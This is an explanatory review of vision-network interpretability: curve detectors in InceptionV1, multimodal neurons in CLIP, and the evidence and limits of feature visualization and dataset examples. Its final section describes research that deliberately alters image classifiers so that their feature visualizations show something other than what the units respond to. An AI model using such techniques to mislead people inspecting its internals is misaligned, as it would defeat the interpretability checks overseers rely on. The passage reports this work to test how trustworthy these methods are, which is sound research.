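# Curve detectors and multimodal neurons: how far single neurons in vision networks have been understood

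## Neurons, the two networks and the tools for studying them

Curve detectors and multimodal neurons are two kinds of unit found in artificial neural networks for vision. A curve detector gives a large output when its part of an image contains a curve at a certain orientation. A multimodal neuron gives a large output when an image shows a particular subject, such as Spider-Man, whether as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. Both kinds emerged without being designed, as the networks learned other tasks. A group at OpenAI and its collaborators described them in 2020 and 2021 while trying to work out what single neurons do and how the connections between neurons produce that behavior.

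This work belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. Much of it appeared in the online journal Distill as the "Circuits thread", a series of short articles that opened in March 2020. The organisers planned to go through one vision network, trying to understand each neuron and its connections. An article could cover a single small group of neurons, an unusually narrow topic for a machine learning paper. They ran the project through an open chat channel, invited critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields, and asked readers to treat the articles as early exploratory research.

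### What a neuron computes

A network for images is a stack of layers. The first layer takes in the pixel values, and each later layer takes in the outputs of the layer before it. In a convolutional network a neuron is one channel of a layer: a single set of weights that the network applies at every position of the image. At position (x, y) the neuron computes

z(x, y) = b + Σ w(u, v, i) · a(x + u, y + v, i)

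Here a(x, y, i) is the output of neuron i of the previous layer at position (x, y). The sum runs over all the neurons i of that layer and over the offsets (u, v) of a small window, say 5 by 5. Training sets the weights w and the bias b. The result z is the neuron's pre-activation. A function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then turns every negative value into zero, which gives the activation:

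activation(x, y) = max(0, z(x, y))

A positive weight means that activity at that offset in neuron i excites the later neuron, and a negative weight means that the activity inhibits it. A neuron "fires" where its activation is above zero. The pre-activation also shows how far a silent neuron was from firing, which the activation does not. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best-studied curve detector has a mean pre-activation of about −200 over ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fires in only 11% of cases.

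The weights in the formula do not depend on x and y. The same small calculation slides across the whole image and leaves one number at each position, so a single neuron yields a map. Run over a photograph of a bicycle, a curve detector would give high values along one stretch of each wheel rim, where the orientation is right, and zeros over most of the rest. (Usage varies a little. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, use "neuron" for one channel at one position and "channel" for the whole map. In the Circuits articles the channel is the neuron.)

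The weights between two convolutional layers therefore form an array with four dimensions: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input neuron and output neuron. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, point out that fixing the input and output neurons leaves a small two-dimensional grid, which a person can look at as a picture. The picture means little until one knows what the two neurons respond to, which is why so much of the work went into characterising neurons one at a time.

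### InceptionV1

The group studied curve detectors in InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Szegedy and colleagues published in 2015. It was trained on ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, around a hundred of which are kinds of dog. The only training signal was whether the network had picked the right category, and there were no labels for curves.

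InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to study by hand. Its layers run from conv2d0 to conv2d2, then mixed3a and mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, and mixed5a and mixed5b. Most authors shorten the mixed names to 3a, 3b, 4a and so on. A neuron's name is its layer and its channel number, so 3b:379 is channel 379 of layer mixed3b. The first five layers, up to 3b, hold 1,056 neurons, and the Circuits papers call them "early vision".

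Inside a "mixed" layer of InceptionV1, the computation splits into parallel branches. In some branches, a 1×1 convolution first reduces the channels to a much smaller number, called the bottleneck, before a 3×3 or 5×5 convolution. The curve detectors of 3b sit in a branch of this kind, so two sets of weights, with a ReLU in between, separate them from the neurons of 3a. To make these weights easier to read, in the Circuits work the two sets are multiplied together and the product is treated as one direct connection. For a 3b neuron with a 5×5 window over the 256 neurons of 3a, this gives 6,400 numbers. How features divide among the branches is still being studied, and *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) examines the question for layers 4a to 4e.

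Voss and colleagues call these products expanded weights, and they give an example where the shortcut misleads. Some neurons in 3b detect object boundaries partly by a change between fine and coarse texture, in either direction. Fine texture on a given side excites them in one case and inhibits them in the other. When one multiplies the weights over two layers, the two effects cancel, and a strong influence looks like none.

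### CLIP

The multimodal neurons come from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a family of models that OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) replaced ImageNet's fixed list of categories with captions. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia.

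A CLIP model has two sides. The vision side turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers, and the text side turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training uses batches of N pairs. For every image i and every caption j in the batch, the model computes a score

s(i, j) = exp(t) · cos(image i, caption j)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and t is a scaling factor that the model also learns. The loss for image i is

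−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σ exp s(i, j) ]

with the sum over all captions j in the batch. This loss is small only if the image's own caption scores well above everybody else's. A matching loss asks of each caption that it pick out its own image, and training minimises the average of the two. Such a loss is called contrastive, since it rewards telling the right pair from the wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each batch holds about a billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 are correct.

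The contrastive objective replaced a harder one, in which the model had to predict the exact words of the caption. That first model learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicted only which words occur, ignoring their order. Switching the baseline to the contrastive objective made it another four times more efficient. The objective matters for the study of neurons because of the kind of knowledge it rewards. Matching a news photograph to its caption can depend on recognising who is in it, and the caption of an image that contains writing often shares some of the words.

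Radford and colleagues trained eight CLIP models. Three use a Vision Transformer, a newer design, for the vision side, and five use a ResNet, a convolutional network. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported the multimodal neurons in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, concentrating on RN50x4, a mid-sized ResNet version that takes about four times the computation of the standard ResNet-50. Although they are called multimodal, these neurons are all on CLIP's vision side. When Goh and colleagues write that one of them responds to text, they mean that it responds to a picture of the written word. CLIP also has a text side, which shaped the vision side during training but plays no part in that response.

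### Feature visualization, dataset examples and attribution

A neuron's formula gives its output for any image, but a person can't tell from the formula what the neuron responds to. Feature visualization is a way to find out by building an image. Because a network is differentiable, one can calculate how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower a chosen neuron's activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert start from random noise, shift all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat. They are searching for the image X that maximises A(X), where A is the neuron's activation over its whole map.

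Optimizing an image to excite a neuron, without further constraints, produces fine noise that strongly activates the neuron but resembles nothing recognizable. Researchers have linked these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network misclassify them. Most of the method's difficulty therefore lies in avoiding such patterns. One option is to penalize differences between neighboring pixels or blur the image at each step, though blurring suppresses real edges along with the noise. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes build up. A third is to restrict the search to images that a second, generative model can produce. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but it can be unclear which features come from the neuron and which from the generative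 model.

Dataset examples are simpler. One runs the network over a collection of real images, such as ImageNet, and picks out those that activate the neuron most strongly, preferably along with some that activate it less. These show what the neuron does on ordinary input, but a photograph contains many things at once, so it can be unclear which of them the neuron is responding to. For example, many of the images that most activate 3b:379 are pictures of clocks, so judging by these alone, it might be a clock detector. An optimized image helps with this problem, since everything in it is there because it raised the activation or because the constraints allowed it.

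The two methods can correct each other. For neuron 143 in 4a, a single optimized image has eyes and downward-curving edges, and suggests the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimized several images together, with an extra term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, but they all had the texture of fur. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

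Attribution asks a narrower question: in this particular image, which earlier neurons made this neuron fire? For a step back of one layer the formula above already contains the answer. The pre-activation is a sum, and each term of it is one earlier neuron's share:

attribution(u, v, i) = w(u, v, i) · a(x + u, y + v, i)

The shares and the bias add up exactly to the pre-activation. Over many layers this addition no longer works because of the ReLUs, and researchers have proposed several competing methods. Cammarata and colleagues attribute only across the single step from 3a to 3b, where they regard activation times weight as generally accepted. Even there it is an approximation, because the bottleneck contains a ReLU. To make the thousands of shares readable, they apply feature visualization to the combination of 3a neurons that the attribution picks out. The resulting image shows which shapes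 in the photograph excited or inhibited 3b:379.

### The dispute over meaningful features

Textbook accounts of deep learning describe a hierarchy in which early layers detect edges, later ones detect parts, and the last ones detect whole objects. Studies of single units had given this some support. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus published figures that suggested some units respond to curves, and later studies, listed in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), found units that respond to object categories in several kinds of vision network.

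Many researchers doubted that single neurons detect features people can understand, or thought that such neurons mattered little. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the Circuits thread, describes several strands of this scepticism. Some work suggested that networks rely mainly on texture, local structure or patterns that people cannot see. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, reported in 2018 that ImageNet-trained networks are biased towards texture. Other work suggested that interpretable neurons exist but matter less than uninterpretable ones, or that researchers had misunderstood the neurons they studied. Olah and colleagues add that many of these papers were more careful than the way people cited them, and that part of the trouble was vocabulary. A neuron that detects dogs and a neuron that detects a fur texture found mostly on dogs will fire for nearly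 the same photographs. To tell them apart, researchers need to test them on images that show the dog and the fur separately, or examine how the network computes the neuron.

*Zoom In* makes three claims, which it calls speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can study them rigorously and understand them. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and a single neuron is the simplest case. The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study rigorously and understand. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. *Zoom In* compares its list to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

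At this point, the researchers' main support for the claim that the typical neuron is understandable was their experience of looking at neurons for thousands of hours. That would do little to persuade a sceptic. The claim about circuits is easier to test, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when somebody edits its weights, and that prediction could prove wrong.

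The essay also identifies the main obstacle as polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimized to activate it contain whiskers and shiny bonnets, rather than some subtle property that cats and cars share. A neuron that fires for a dog's head seen from the left or from the right is not polysemantic, because the varied images still have one subject. Polysemantic neurons make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can consider separately. Olah and colleagues suspected that such neurons come from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

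Cammarata and colleagues deliberately chose curve detectors as a test case in this dispute. Almost everyone accepts that the first layer of a vision network contains edge detectors, while hardly any sceptic would accept that a neuron detects faces on the evidence of a few pictures. Curve detectors fall between these two cases. Curves are also easy to draw by computer at any angle and radius, and the neurons that detect them are only a few layers from the pixels, so one can trace every connection back to the input. The team hoped to persuade sceptics that at least these neurons really detect curves or, failing that, to find out exactly where the disagreement lies.

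## Testing the claim that a neuron detects curves

"This neuron detects curves" can mean several things, and evidence for one may leave the others open. The weakest claim is that when the neuron fires strongly on part of a photograph, that part reliably contains a curve. This is easy to show, and few sceptics would dispute it. *Curve Detectors* divides what they might dispute into four claims about ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1.

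| Claim | Content | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The curve itself makes the neuron fire, and not something that tends to accompany curves | Plain curves that leave the neuron silent, or the accompanying thing exciting it with no curve present |
| Generality | The neuron fires for curves of many radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture | A neuron that fires only for one radius, or only for dark rims on a light background |
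| Purity | The neuron has no second function | An unrelated kind of image that regularly makes it fire |
| Family | Together the ten neurons cover every orientation | An orientation at which a clear curve excites none of them |

Purity, the claim that the neuron detects only curves, is the hardest to establish because it is a negative claim about all possible images. Experiments can at best show that any second function is rare or weak. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments do not fully exclude rare cases where a curve detector fires for something else.

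Cammarata and colleagues also do not count weak responses to straight edges or angles against the purity claim, because they think these follow from how the network builds a curve detector out of simpler parts. That is reasonable, but someone then has to decide which weak responses are related to curves. This is easy when a neuron fires for both cats and cars, but harder when the weak response is to a bent line.

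The ten neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues reserve the name "curve detector" for simple neurons like these and exclude neurons that use curves to detect circles, spirals or S-shapes. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) count 30 curve-related neurons of all kinds in layer 3b.

### Photographs that make 3b:379 fire

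The case for causality starts with feature visualization. Every time the team optimised an image to activate one of the ten neurons, they got a curve, even when they added a term that rewards variety. They regard this as evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire and don't just correlate with their firing, though other researchers have doubts about the method. The result is also some evidence that each neuron responds only to curves, since a neuron with two equally strong triggers would probably have produced two kinds of image.

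But an optimised image shows what excites a neuron most, so if the neuron also responds weakly to something quite different, the optimised images may leave that out. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a channel in the last group of layers of ResNet-50, another image classifier, that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Someone who looked only at the photographs that excite this channel most would have called it a snow detector.

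To find out whether the curve neurons hide anything similar, the team examined one of them, 3b:379, over its whole range. In the 11% of cases in which it fires, its activations follow an exponential distribution, which one can recognise because the logarithm of the frequency falls along a straight line:

p(a) = (1/m) · exp(−a/m), for a > 0

Here m is the mean of the positive activations. Each equal increase in activation cuts the frequency by the same factor, so strong activations are too rare to see on an ordinary plot of the distribution.

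The team then drew images at random from each part of this range, including the part below zero:

- The highest activations come from curves much like the optimised image.
- Weakly positive ones come from flawed curves, which are too flat, say, or turned a little away from the best orientation.
- Around zero are straight lines and images without any arc, together with some curves about 45 degrees off.
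- The most negative pre-activations come from curves more than 45 degrees off.

Curves at the wrong orientation inhibit the neuron most strongly, which would be unlikely if it responded to something that accompanies curves, such as metal rims or smooth surfaces. The network seems to compute how well a curve fits one orientation, and to score a curve at the wrong orientation lower than no curve at all.

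Sorting photographs cannot show whether the neuron responds to clocks or to their curved rims. Cammarata and colleagues tested this using attribution from layer 3a and found that the curves in the photographs accounted for the firing.

In the most laborious test, Nick Cammarata, the article's first author, sorted more than 800 images by hand into four categories without seeing the activations. A random sample of ImageNet would have included almost no images that activated the neuron strongly, so the team drew a fixed number from each 100-unit range of activation. A "curve" has an orientation similar to the neuron's optimised image and spans most of the width of the patch. An "imperfect curve" is similar but has at least one significant defect, such as an angle that interrupts the arc. An "opposing curve" is oriented more than 45 degrees away from the optimised image, and an "unrelated" image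 contains no curve.

The labels separated cleanly across the neuron's range of activations, which supports causality and, for this one neuron, purity. However, many images that excited the neuron were labelled "unrelated". *Curve Detectors* explains that the labeller missed curves in these images. After labelling hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell a faint curve from an illusion. Attribution pictures for the disputed images often contained subtle curves, and the paper suggests that 3b:379 is a "superhuman curve detector" on such images.

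This reply is weaker than the rest of the case. The attribution is a product of activations and weights, and the weights into 3b:379 from the early curve detectors of layer 3a are themselves arranged along a curve. If an image contains only clutter, some of it will fall on positive weights and trace part of an arc. We would therefore expect a faint curve in the attribution picture if the photograph contains one, but also, to some degree, if the neuron has misfired on noise. New labellers working more slowly could separate the two cases, as could an experiment that erased the supposed curve and left the clutter.

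### What to make of the weak firings

A sceptic could object that, under the exponential distribution, strong firings are too rare to show on a plot, so it may not matter that almost all of them are responses to curves. Most of the neuron's firings are weak, and most of the weak ones are responses to images labelled as having no proper curve.

Suppose someone runs a hypothetical neuron on 100,000 image patches and knows whether a person would call each one a curve. For simplicity, suppose the neuron has only four levels of activation.

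| Activation | Patches | Labelled as curves | Total activation | Part of it from curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 200 | 900 | 600 | 180,000 | 120,000 |
| 800 | 100 | 98 | 80,000 | 78,400 |
| All | 100,000 | 4,698 | 460,000 | 218,400 |

When this neuron fires most strongly, 98% of the patches are curves. But it looks like a poor curve detector if all firings are counted equally, because weak firings outnumber strong ones a hundred to one and so only 1,698 of its 11,000 firings (15%) come from curves.

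But later layers do not count firings. They multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, so one activation of 800 moves the next layer as much as forty activations of 20. The team therefore proposed a different measure, which they call contribution to expected value. The expected value of a neuron's activation is the sum of a · p(a) over all activation levels a, and each level contributes its own term to that sum. With the hand labels one can split each term among the four classes. The share of a class c is

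share(c) = Σ a · p(a) · P(c | a) / Σ a · p(a)

where P(c | a) is the fraction of images at activation a that have the label c. For the invented neuron, curves have a share of 218,400 out of 460,000, or 47%, about three times their share of the firings. For the real 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together come to 55%.

The exponential shape alone shows roughly how much this weighting matters. If the distribution is exactly exponential, 63% of firings are below the mean, but they account for only 26% of the total activation. The 5% of firings that exceed three times the mean account for 20%, a substantial share but still a minority.

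Cammarata and colleagues call the measure conservative because some operations in the network favour large values even more. Max pooling, for example, passes on only the highest activation in each small neighbourhood. The result depends heavily on how activations are weighted. If one weighted the invented neuron by the square of its activation, curves would account for 84%. The percentages 15, 47 and 84 all describe the same neuron, so the 55% means little as a grade for 3b:379. Its more limited use is to rebut the objection that the neuron's clear-cut behaviour is too rare to affect anything.

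It also leaves 45% for images that Cammarata did not label as even imperfect curves of the right kind. *Curve Detectors* attributes this to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire, which may explain some of it. The figure depends heavily on the lowest activation levels, where each labelled image stands for a huge number of photographs and faint curves are hardest to judge, so changing a few labels could raise or lower it.

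Evidence from other work suggests that weak firings are not just noise, at least for neurons in general. Oikarinen and Weng set the channels of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's loss and accuracy changed on each image of the ImageNet validation set. They then ranked the images by how strongly they excited the channel and added up the changes. The top 0.2% of images (100 per channel) accounted for 1.5% of a channel's total effect on average, the top tenth for 31%, and the top half for 77%. In the first layer, the top tenth accounted for only 12%, barely more than its proportional share. A channel has more effect on a strongly exciting image than on a typical one, but most of its total effect comes from images that excite it less.

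Those numbers do not apply directly to 3b:379, because Oikarinen and Weng ranked images by the channel's average activation over the whole map, and a curve detector that activates strongly at a single spot can have a low average. Still, the numbers support labeling images across the whole range, and they make the 45% harder to dismiss.

The opposite problem is that the neuron misses curves. Most natural ImageNet photographs in the curve class make 3b:379 fire weakly or not at all, which seems to contradict the claim of generality. *Curve Detectors* acknowledges this and explains why it includes no precision-recall curve, the usual plot of how reliable a detector is against how much it finds. Recall is the fraction of all curves that a detector catches. Estimating it requires finding all the curves in the cases where the neuron is silent, and there are so many of these cases that small errors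 would make the estimate unreliable.

The invented neuron illustrates this. Of its 89,000 silent patches, 3,000 are labelled "curve", which is most of the 4,698 curves in the table. The neuron therefore appears to catch only 36% of curves if every firing counts, and 2% if only the strongest firings count. But if the labeller wrongly called 3% of the silent patches curves, that error would account for 2,670 of the 3,000. With accurate labels, the same neuron would appear to catch most of the curves.

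Labelling errors of a few percent could create the worrying pattern, so the authors' reply is plausible. But the evidence that they did comes from the visual judgment of one person, who knew the hypothesis and had grown tired of looking at curves. The neuron's recall on natural photographs can't be determined from these data. The claim that it detects curves in general has to be supported by images in which the presence of a curve is beyond dispute.

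### Rotated photographs and drawn shapes

Another reason to test a neuron on more than the photographs that make it fire is that those photographs alone can't show that a label is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a made-up neuron and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires only for the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". "Animal" fits those three pictures equally well, but the neuron stays silent for the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which are also animals. The paper tests 18 measures for scoring a neuron's label and finds that only five can reliably tell a correct label from one that is too broad or too narrow. Scoring only the inputs that strongly excite the neuron is not one of the five.

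An overly broad label for a curve detector would be something like "any outline that runs in a particular direction". Testing this label requires outlines that run in that direction but aren't curved.

The team first took photographs that excite one of the ten neurons, rotated them through a full circle, and recorded all ten neurons at every angle. They plotted the results as a joint tuning curve, adapted from visual neuroscience, where a tuning curve records how a cell's response changes with one property of the stimulus. Each neuron's response forms a bell-shaped bump around its own best orientation, and as one neuron's response dies away its neighbour's begins. This is direct evidence that the neurons form a family tuned to different orientations. It also helps establish what causes the responses. Rotating a picture of a clock doesn't change the object, its colours or its materials, so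 a neuron responding to any of those would not have stopped responding when the picture was turned.

The team then used a small program to draw curves of any orientation and radius, and plotted each neuron's response as a heatmap over those two variables. Experimenters have long used such drawings to study the brain, and Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, had already tested the units of an image classifier the way physiologists test cells. They found many units that respond to the curvature of a boundary wherever it lies in the image, with a selectivity approaching that of cells in V4, a middle stage of the primate visual system.

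Some of the drawn curves raised the neurons' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. The activations do not follow a bell curve, so such values are less rare than they would be under one. If 11% of activations are positive and those follow an exact exponential distribution, 24 standard deviations is about eleven times the mean positive activation, and roughly two image positions in a million would exceed it. That is still very high, and the drawing that produced it contained no clock, wheel or metal. The strongest drawings also matched the optimised images in orientation and curvature. This is probably the article's best single piece of evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire.

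The region of strong response on the heatmap is roughly a triangle because the more tightly a curve bends, the wider the range of orientations at which it excites the neuron. A tight arc passes through more directions than a nearly straight line, so some part of it matches the neuron over a wider range of rotations. A complete circle would match at any rotation.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later repeated the drawn-curve test on the 3b neurons, using a version of the network for different software. She first corrected an error in one of that version's normalisation steps, which had significantly changed the model's behaviour. In her plots of the responses in standard deviations, each neuron again responds strongly within its own band of orientations.

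The team also varied whether the drawn shapes were filled and whether they had colour, and report that the neurons' responses are largely indifferent to both. The neurons do not need any particular colour at the boundary, but according to Olah and colleagues, they respond somewhat more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour. They also report that the optimised images have bright, opposed hues on either side of the line.

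The remaining possibility is that the neurons respond to any shape pointing the right way, since they accept a wide range of radii and respond partially even to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations. The team couldn't test every shape, so they chose angles, which have two straight arms that meet at a corner. On the heatmap, the responses to angles form two thin lines, each marking the positions in which one arm lies along the tangent of the neuron's ideal curve. The response is strongest where the lines touch, because the angle as a whole comes closest to that curve there.

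Next, the team rounded the corner in stages until the angle became an arc. With each stage the peak response rose, and the empty space between the two lines filled in to form the triangle. An angle with one well-placed arm excited the neuron less than a curve did, so the neuron does not simply respond to any outline in the right direction. Its response grows with how much of the outline follows the curve.

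This gives some support to the allowance in the purity claim, and it may explain part of the weak activity in ImageNet. Photographs contain many edges and corners but far fewer clean arcs of the right orientation. A neuron that responds in proportion to a partial match will therefore often fire weakly for images that a person would reasonably label "unrelated". Whether to call such a neuron pure is partly a matter of definition. It is certainly unlike the ResNet channel that responds to both snow and dogs, because no series of small changes leads sensibly from snow to dogs.

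Within the heatmaps' triangle, the response breaks up into thin wisps instead of varying smoothly, so two drawings that a person can barely tell apart may produce responses that differ by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues call the neurons fragile and report the same of other neuron families, starting with the edge detectors in the second layer. They varied only two properties of the drawings, and they expect the neurons to be more fragile when all possible pixel changes are considered.

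This variation weakens the claim of generality most near the activation threshold. At the peak, near 24, a drop of several standard deviations still leaves a strong response, but near the threshold it can turn the neuron off. Real photographs mostly produce activations close to the threshold, so the neuron probably misses some natural curves for reasons that orientation and radius would not predict. Generality therefore holds for typical responses across the range of drawn curves, but it does not guarantee a response to any particular curve.

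To compare whole families of neurons, the team compressed the heatmaps into radial tuning curves, which show orientation as the angle around a circle and response strength as the distance from the centre. (*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses the same kind of plot for features of a newer type of vision network.) InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four successive layers, and the plots for the earlier layers are less tidy. In conv2d2, some curve neurons are small detectors for several concentric arcs, and others detect a line with shorter lines sticking out of it. The conv2d2 neurons also respond weakly to a range of orientations 180 degrees from their main range. The team calls these secondary responses echoes. The curve detectors in 3a also have echoes, but the ones in 3b do not.

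The echoes matter for purity because they show that the test can detect a second response, since it found one in two layers and none in the next. But the test uses only curves, so it can expose a second function only if that function involves curves. The same limit applies to later evidence from *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), a hand-made network whose neurons approximate the natural ones on drawn curves. The main check for responses to anything other than curves is the set of labelled photographs, which covers only one neuron out of ten.

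The radial plot gives weaker support than the joint tuning curve for the claim that this family of neurons covers all orientations. The ten neurons leave two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. "Double curve" neurons, which each respond to two orientations, partly fill these gaps. The claim was therefore too strong for the ten neurons alone, though they are plainly rotated versions of one another.

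### The response to small perpendicular lines

Curve neurons also fire slightly more when short lines stand at right angles to the curve, pointing inwards or outwards like the teeth of a comb. Nobody predicted this effect, which is called combing and is easiest to see in the optimised images. It appears in curve detectors from many networks, including ones trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places. Line detectors and practically every shape detector built from lines show it too. There is a faint biological parallel in a macaque monkey, where researchers ran a search similar to feature visualization on a cell in V4 and found that a circle with lines protruding from it was among the most exciting stimuli.

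The article gives several possible explanations for combing but no conclusion about which is right. One is that many curved objects have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. Combing might also let the same neurons help detect fur, which sticks out from an animal's outline. Contrast could be another reason, because a curve detector responds to a change between the curve and its surroundings, and lines that run across the curve may provide a larger change than a plain background.

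The last explanation is that combing is a by-product of how the neurons are connected. A line or curve detector has to distinguish one strong line from a texture of parallel stripes. It seems to do this partly through weak inhibition from parallel lines beside the curve. Perpendicular lines in conv2d0 inhibit edge detectors in conv2d1. By responding positively to perpendicular lines, a later neuron may get the effect of inhibiting a neuron that would otherwise excite it. This inhibition is limited, because an activation cannot fall below zero, and it requires no dedicated neurons. On this account, combing would not represent anything useful about the world.

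Whichever explanation is right, combing qualifies the claim that the neuron detects curves. Other things being equal, the neuron responds more strongly to a curve with small lines across it than to a plain one. The marks around a clock's rim may be one reason clocks rank so high among the photographs that excite the neuron, even though it is not a clock detector.

The team also used attribution to curve neurons to trace the outlines in photographs. The method separated lines and curves clearly, but combing appeared again, as unwanted perpendicular strokes along the traced edges. In another prototype, they adjusted the equations of smooth curves, instead of pixels, until the drawing excited the curve neurons. Combined with neurons that respond to butterflies, this produced equations for the outline of a butterfly in a photograph. The neurons' ability to guide a drawing in such varied settings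 is mild support for generality. The team did not compare their methods in detail with established curve-tracing algorithms, which they thought would probably do better.

### A curve detector that turned out to detect cups

In 4a, the fourth layer with curve neurons, simply calling a neuron a curve detector is no longer adequate. On drawn curves, neuron 4a:406 behaves like a detector for upward-facing curves, except that it also responds to curves at two other angles. By the standards applied to 3b, it would count as a curve detector with a puzzling second function.

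The photographs that excite 4a:406 show the tops of cups and pans, seen at a slant. From that angle a circular rim appears as an ellipse, whose outline has stretches at several orientations. This explains the responses that made no sense for a flat arc. Cammarata and colleagues conclude that the neuron is better understood as a detector of circles tilted in three dimensions. This fits with the fact that many of the curve neurons in 4a are in the branch with 5×5 windows, which seems to specialise in three-dimensional shape.

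Here the drawings were misleading and the photographs corrected the mistake, the reverse of what happened with the clocks. Drawn curves can show only how a neuron responds to the properties the experimenter thought to vary. Orientation and radius were a good choice for 3b:379 but the wrong description of 4a:406, and the only hint of this was an untidy plot that one could easily have put down to a minor impurity.

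The new label is also provisional, because a flat ellipse can have the same outline as a tilted rim, and the photographs alone do not establish that depth affects the response. Testing this would require comparing responses to plain ellipses and to rendered cups with shading and sides. The paper presents the case as an example of how subjective interpretation can be. People think of curves and coffee cups as different kinds of thing, and neurons in most of the network divide the same way, but in 4a the two categories blend and the researcher has to make a judgement call.

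## Whether feature visualization shows what a neuron does

The claim that curves make 3b:379 fire rests partly on optimised images. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues argue that feature visualization and attribution establish a causal link, because running the neuron in reverse produces a curve. The idea goes back to *Feature Visualization*, where Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert recommended optimization to separate what causes a neuron's behaviour from what only correlates with it.

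Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Whatever appears in the optimised image is there because it raised the neuron's activation.
2. A curve appears on every run, even when an extra term rewards variety.
3. The person looking at the image picks out the property that matters, which here means the curve and not, say, the contrasting colours on either side of it.
4. The neuron responds to photographs for the same reasons that it responds to optimised images.

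If all four hold, curves make the neuron fire in photographs too. It would not follow that nothing else does.

The first premise is true almost by construction, apart from the influence of the constraints. However, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the problem is generally non-convex, so gradient ascent finds a local peak and may miss others. Repeated runs with the variety term reduce this worry for the curve detectors. The serious doubts are about the viewer's judgement and the step from optimised images to photographs.

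### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the step to photographs can fail completely. They built a unit that responds to one thing in photographs and produces a visualization of another. Their example uses two existing output units of InceptionV1, F for feathers and D for donuts, and a small added classifier E. The classifier gives 1 for a natural image and 0 for any image from an optimization run, including the early, noisy stages. Three more units combine these outputs:

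B = max(0, D − k·E)

C = max(0, F + k·E − k)

A = B + C

The constant k is at least as large as any value of D or F. For example, suppose that k is 100, D is 3 and F is 5. On a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 5, and A copies the feather unit. During optimization, E is 0, so B is 3, C is 0, and A copies the donut unit. Gradient ascent on A therefore produces a donut, although the donut unit has no effect on A in photographs.

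Geirhos and colleagues attached such a circuit to every unit in the last layer. This let them replace each unit's visualization with that of another class or with an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier occasionally mistook one kind of image for the other.

Their second method needs no classifier, because optimised images usually excite a unit much more than any photograph does. They added units with a bias so negative that only such extreme inputs switch them on. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then gave nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change. Bladon and Bent (2026) report a similar gap in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, where they optimised images on a model that predicts brain responses. Their images raised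 the predicted response of a face-selective area to about four times its level for a photograph of a face.

An attacker can also adjust a network's existing weights instead of adding parts. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) reports a ResNet-50 whose "wolf spider" output has a visualization closer to a Dalmatian, while the network keeps a test accuracy of about 75%. Dataset examples are vulnerable too, and *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) targets both these and optimised images.

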